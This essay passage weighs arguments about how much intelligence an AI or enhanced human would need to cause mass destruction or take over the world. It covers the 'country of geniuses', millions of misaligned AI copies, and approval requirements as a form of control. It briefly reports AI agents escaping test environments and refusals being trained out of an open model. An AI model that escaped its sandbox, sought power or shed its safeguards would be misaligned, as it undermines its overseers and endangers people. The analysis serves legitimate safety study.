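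Human history is one reason to think that the level of intelligence needed for a catastrophe is low. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, observes that horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years, through four mass extinctions, without ever endangering themselves. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture, but only about another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer pandemics. Klotz's "existential risk paradox" is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy in nature that leads a species to threaten its own existence.

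In Klotz's view, the danger comes from intelligence itself, not from misalignment. The same understanding of physics led to both modern electronics and the atomic bomb, so Klotz expects even a well-aligned artificial mind to pose this danger.

The history is good evidence that human intelligence is enough to build weapons that could kill a large part of humanity. It is weaker evidence about a takeover, because a whole civilisation, not one mind, produced nuclear weapons, and no country has used them to rule the world. Klotz also measures success by how long a species lasts, and humans have existed for only 300,000 years, which is too short to show that intelligence makes a species die out sooner.

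In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) concludes that superintelligence is a secondary concern. He distinguishes a central system, which does the thinking, from the peripheral systems through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories and speech. No mind can hurt anyone without peripheral systems, and an ordinary one can do enormous harm if they are powerful. Stalin's security apparatus killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938, but Sotos points out that Stalin's brain couldn't have done this in Switzerland.

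People already control peripheral systems that could end civilisation, so Sotos treats a superintelligence as one more finger on the trigger. Suppose N people are able to end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does it is

median lifespan of civilisation = ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)).

With 3,000 capable biologists and a P of one in a million, the median is 231 years, and one more mind with the same P shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 such biologists, the median is 23 years, and one more mind shortens it by less than seven hours.

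But a superintelligence might be far more likely to act than a biologist. Sotos considers one with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates to 50,000 more biologists. He doesn't give the resulting lifespan of civilisation, but adding 50,000 biologists to the original 3,000 cuts it from 231 years to about 13. By his formula, a superintelligence matters unless it is unlikely to be hostile or humans are already about to destroy themselves. The formula leaves out takeovers because it counts only ways for civilisation to end.

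His practical advice to secure laboratories and weapons is better than his conclusion, because it protects against both human attackers and AI. It can also give people time to stop an AI's plan while the system is still getting what it needs, since even a brilliant plan may require things that don't exist yet, such as radio transmitters every thousand feet around the world.

### Power in anyone's hands

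The physicist Michael Nielsen also thinks people pay too much attention to rogue AI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever has it, including people. His argument has three steps:

1. Nature may allow a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people.
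2. Superintelligence would speed up science, so it could find such a recipe much sooner than people would.
3. Once many people have access to such systems, somebody will use the recipe.

Developers can train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks this safeguard is unstable. He cites a study in which researchers spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Some people would want this help. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and some of its members were trying to bring about the apocalypse.

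Few people have both the skill and the wish to kill millions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that the two may be negatively correlated, since someone with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a good career and a lot to lose. AI could give the same ability to someone without that training or career. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Amodei admits that most disturbed people may not have the patience for a project that takes months, but he considers that a flimsy protection.

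If they are right, how much intelligence mass killing would take depends mostly on which technologies are possible, and an intelligence may not need goals of its own to find a deadly one. The least certain part of the argument is that such a technology exists. Nielsen thinks a recipe for ruin probably exists, but he says that nobody knows of one yet and that an acquaintance whose judgement he respects thinks it extremely unlikely. Materials can also be a barrier. The weapons designer Ted Taylor believed there was a very simple way to make a nuclear bomb, but as far as anyone knows nobody has built one that way, perhaps because the fuel is so hard to get.

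Nielsen's claim that control of AI isn't fundamental is too strong. A misaligned superintelligence could look for a recipe for ruin on its own initiative, while one that reliably refused harmful requests would at least not help people look for it. But he is right that well-behaved AI isn't enough if anyone can remove the good behaviour.

### Many ordinary geniuses

A takeover might not require any single mind far beyond human level, since digital minds can be numerous and fast. Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten actions for every one of ours. He thinks it would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Its citizens would have no bodies, but they could control existing robots, design new ones, or persuade or pay people to act for them.

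Fifty million minds at ten times human speed do as much thinking as 500 million people. That is about a sixteenth of the world's population, but people spend very little of their time thinking about how to defend themselves from AI. One company might already have the hardware to run 20 million AI researchers, a smaller group that would pose the same kind of threat.

In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, so AI can defeat some real defences long before it could defeat all of them.

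### Why being clever isn't enough

Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from the other side of the world. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of other people have discovered, and from the trade, banking and communication that let them work together.

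So we shouldn't expect a mind somewhat smarter than any human to invent weapons somewhat better than humanity's. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Grace thinks that anyone who expects one clever machine to match such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

Grace adds that other advantages often outweigh intelligence. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 more per year than people of average intelligence. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power. An AI may have none of these, and working doesn't make it richer if its wages go to its owner.

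In *When Machines Improve Machines* and a companion essay, Vinding similarly argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Many machines already reach 15 to 40 percent of the greatest efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double at most twice. He thinks people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, then assume that better thinking improves that ability in every respect. To avoid this mistake, the A in the threshold model has to mean skill at tasks with a given set of tools, since otherwise a president would become more intelligent by taking office.

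These arguments make it very unlikely that a single system slightly above human level could quickly take over the world, but they are less reassuring about large numbers of copies. Grace accepts that AI is probably better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, and that a society-sized group of AIs could achieve as much as a human society. Genewein and colleagues think AI culture could eventually evolve much faster than human culture. If shared knowledge is what made humans powerful, AIs' ability to build and share knowledge should worry us more than a high IQ would.

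Grace also tests the argument for catastrophe by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power and can do things that no individual can, yet few people expect them to destroy the world. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or call the police. Grace anticipates this and says that the argument about AI then has to mention the difference. That seems right, and the difference is easy to state, since a company staffed entirely by copies of one misaligned AI would have nobody inside to object.

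### Waiting for the world

Another reason to expect a high threshold is that intelligence alone is rarely enough to complete a project. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could similarly limit a very intelligent system: slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, the laws of physics and people. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. People can slow down even a good idea through laws, habits and institutions.

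Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time. A smarter scientist might find a way to test a drug on cells instead of animals, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, the discoveries that drive biology could come at least ten times as fast, because some past discoveries could have been made much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes.

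Faster thinking would have helped the Manhattan Project only up to a point. If the project took 100,000 people three years, that is 300,000 years of work. Twenty million AI researchers could do that much thinking in five and a half days. But most of the project's workers were building and running factories, and faster thinking could not have enriched the uranium in a week.

Chaos could also spoil a takeover, because a long plan has many chances to go wrong. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 90 percent chance of working, the whole plan has a 12 percent chance of working. Raising each step's chance to 95 percent raises the plan's chance only to 36 percent. But a clever system would look for shorter plans and change them as events unfolded, so chaos makes a takeover harder without ruling it out.

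Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put a number on the returns to intelligence. In his simulation, an agent tests ideas one at a time. A share β of the time, it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a share r of the ideas are useful. The chance that it picks a useful idea is therefore

β + (1 − β) × r.

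Suppose β is 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If 5 percent of ideas are useful, the ordinary agent picks a useful one 14.5 percent of the time and the superintelligent agent 90.5 percent, so the superintelligent agent progresses about six times as fast. If half of the ideas are useful, it progresses only 1.7 times as fast. Its advantage can never exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1), however rare useful ideas are.

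The length of each test mattered more. When tests took 100 times as long, as physical experiments might compared with digital ones, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Requiring approval for certain steps also hurt intelligent agents most, because they wasted little time otherwise. When tests were quick, the approval requirement cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

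The ninefold limit comes entirely from the choice of 0.1 for an ordinary agent. If the right value were 0.001, the limit would be 900-fold. Luuk's agent also works alone, whereas millions of copies of an AI could run many experiments at once. But his point about waiting doesn't depend on these numbers, and it suggests a way to raise the threshold without making AI less intelligent. Banks, laboratories and armies can require several people to approve a dangerous action, or require a physical key that software can't turn.

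Luuk accepts that the protection is weak where everything happens on computers. It is also weak where a dangerous weapon already exists and only one safeguard protects it, because an attacker would not need to invent anything.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in the real world, so computation alone is unlikely to give a machine the near-omniscient power that catastrophe scenarios assume. But a takeover doesn't require near-omniscience, because the winner of a contest only has to be better than the opponent. A hacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. Extra intelligence can therefore bring large returns in war, politics and computer security, where the opponents are people, even if it brings small returns in medicine, where the obstacles are natural.

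The case that a catastrophe would need high intelligence is therefore strongest if a single machine has to invent new physical technology quickly, and much weaker if millions of copies can spend years hacking, persuading people and gaining access to existing weapons.

### One enhanced genius, or a thousand

By contrast, one biologically enhanced genius almost certainly could not take over the world by thinking. Grace says that a set of AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't do it, and the same should be true of a person. A person would also have to sleep and could be in only one place at a time.

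But an enhanced human would start with most of the advantages that Grace thinks an AI would lack. They could own property, vote, make friends and run for office. If they became the leader of a nuclear power, they might do terrible damage, but so might a leader of average intelligence. A person may have an easier route to power than a single AI of the same intelligence, at least until people start giving AI systems similar rights and responsibilities.

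A thousand enhanced geniuses would make a formidable research institute, but they would number only a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's workforce, and most of them would probably not join a conspiracy. Twenty million AIs could do as much research in half an hour as these thousand people could in a year. To come close to Amodei's "country of geniuses", a government would have to enhance tens of millions of people, who would take decades to grow up and would often disagree with one another.

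The level of intelligence needed for mass destruction is a greater worry. Nielsen rejects human enhancement as a solution to the danger from AI because he thinks greater intellectual ability gives access to catastrophic technologies. He writes that "the problem isn't whether intelligence is carbon or silicon-based". Sotos discusses only machines but says his analysis is straightforward to extend to other kinds of mind.

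In Sotos's example, adding 1,000 enhanced biologists to the original 3,000, each with the same yearly chance of ending civilisation, would shorten civilisation's median lifespan from 231 years to 173. But enhanced biologists could also develop vaccines and better ways to detect an outbreak. If their work made each of the 4,000 a quarter less likely to end civilisation, the median would return to 231 years, and a larger reduction would make civilisation safer than it was without them. Nielsen expects enhancement to increase the danger, but this depends on whether the new geniuses are better at finding weapons or at defending against them.
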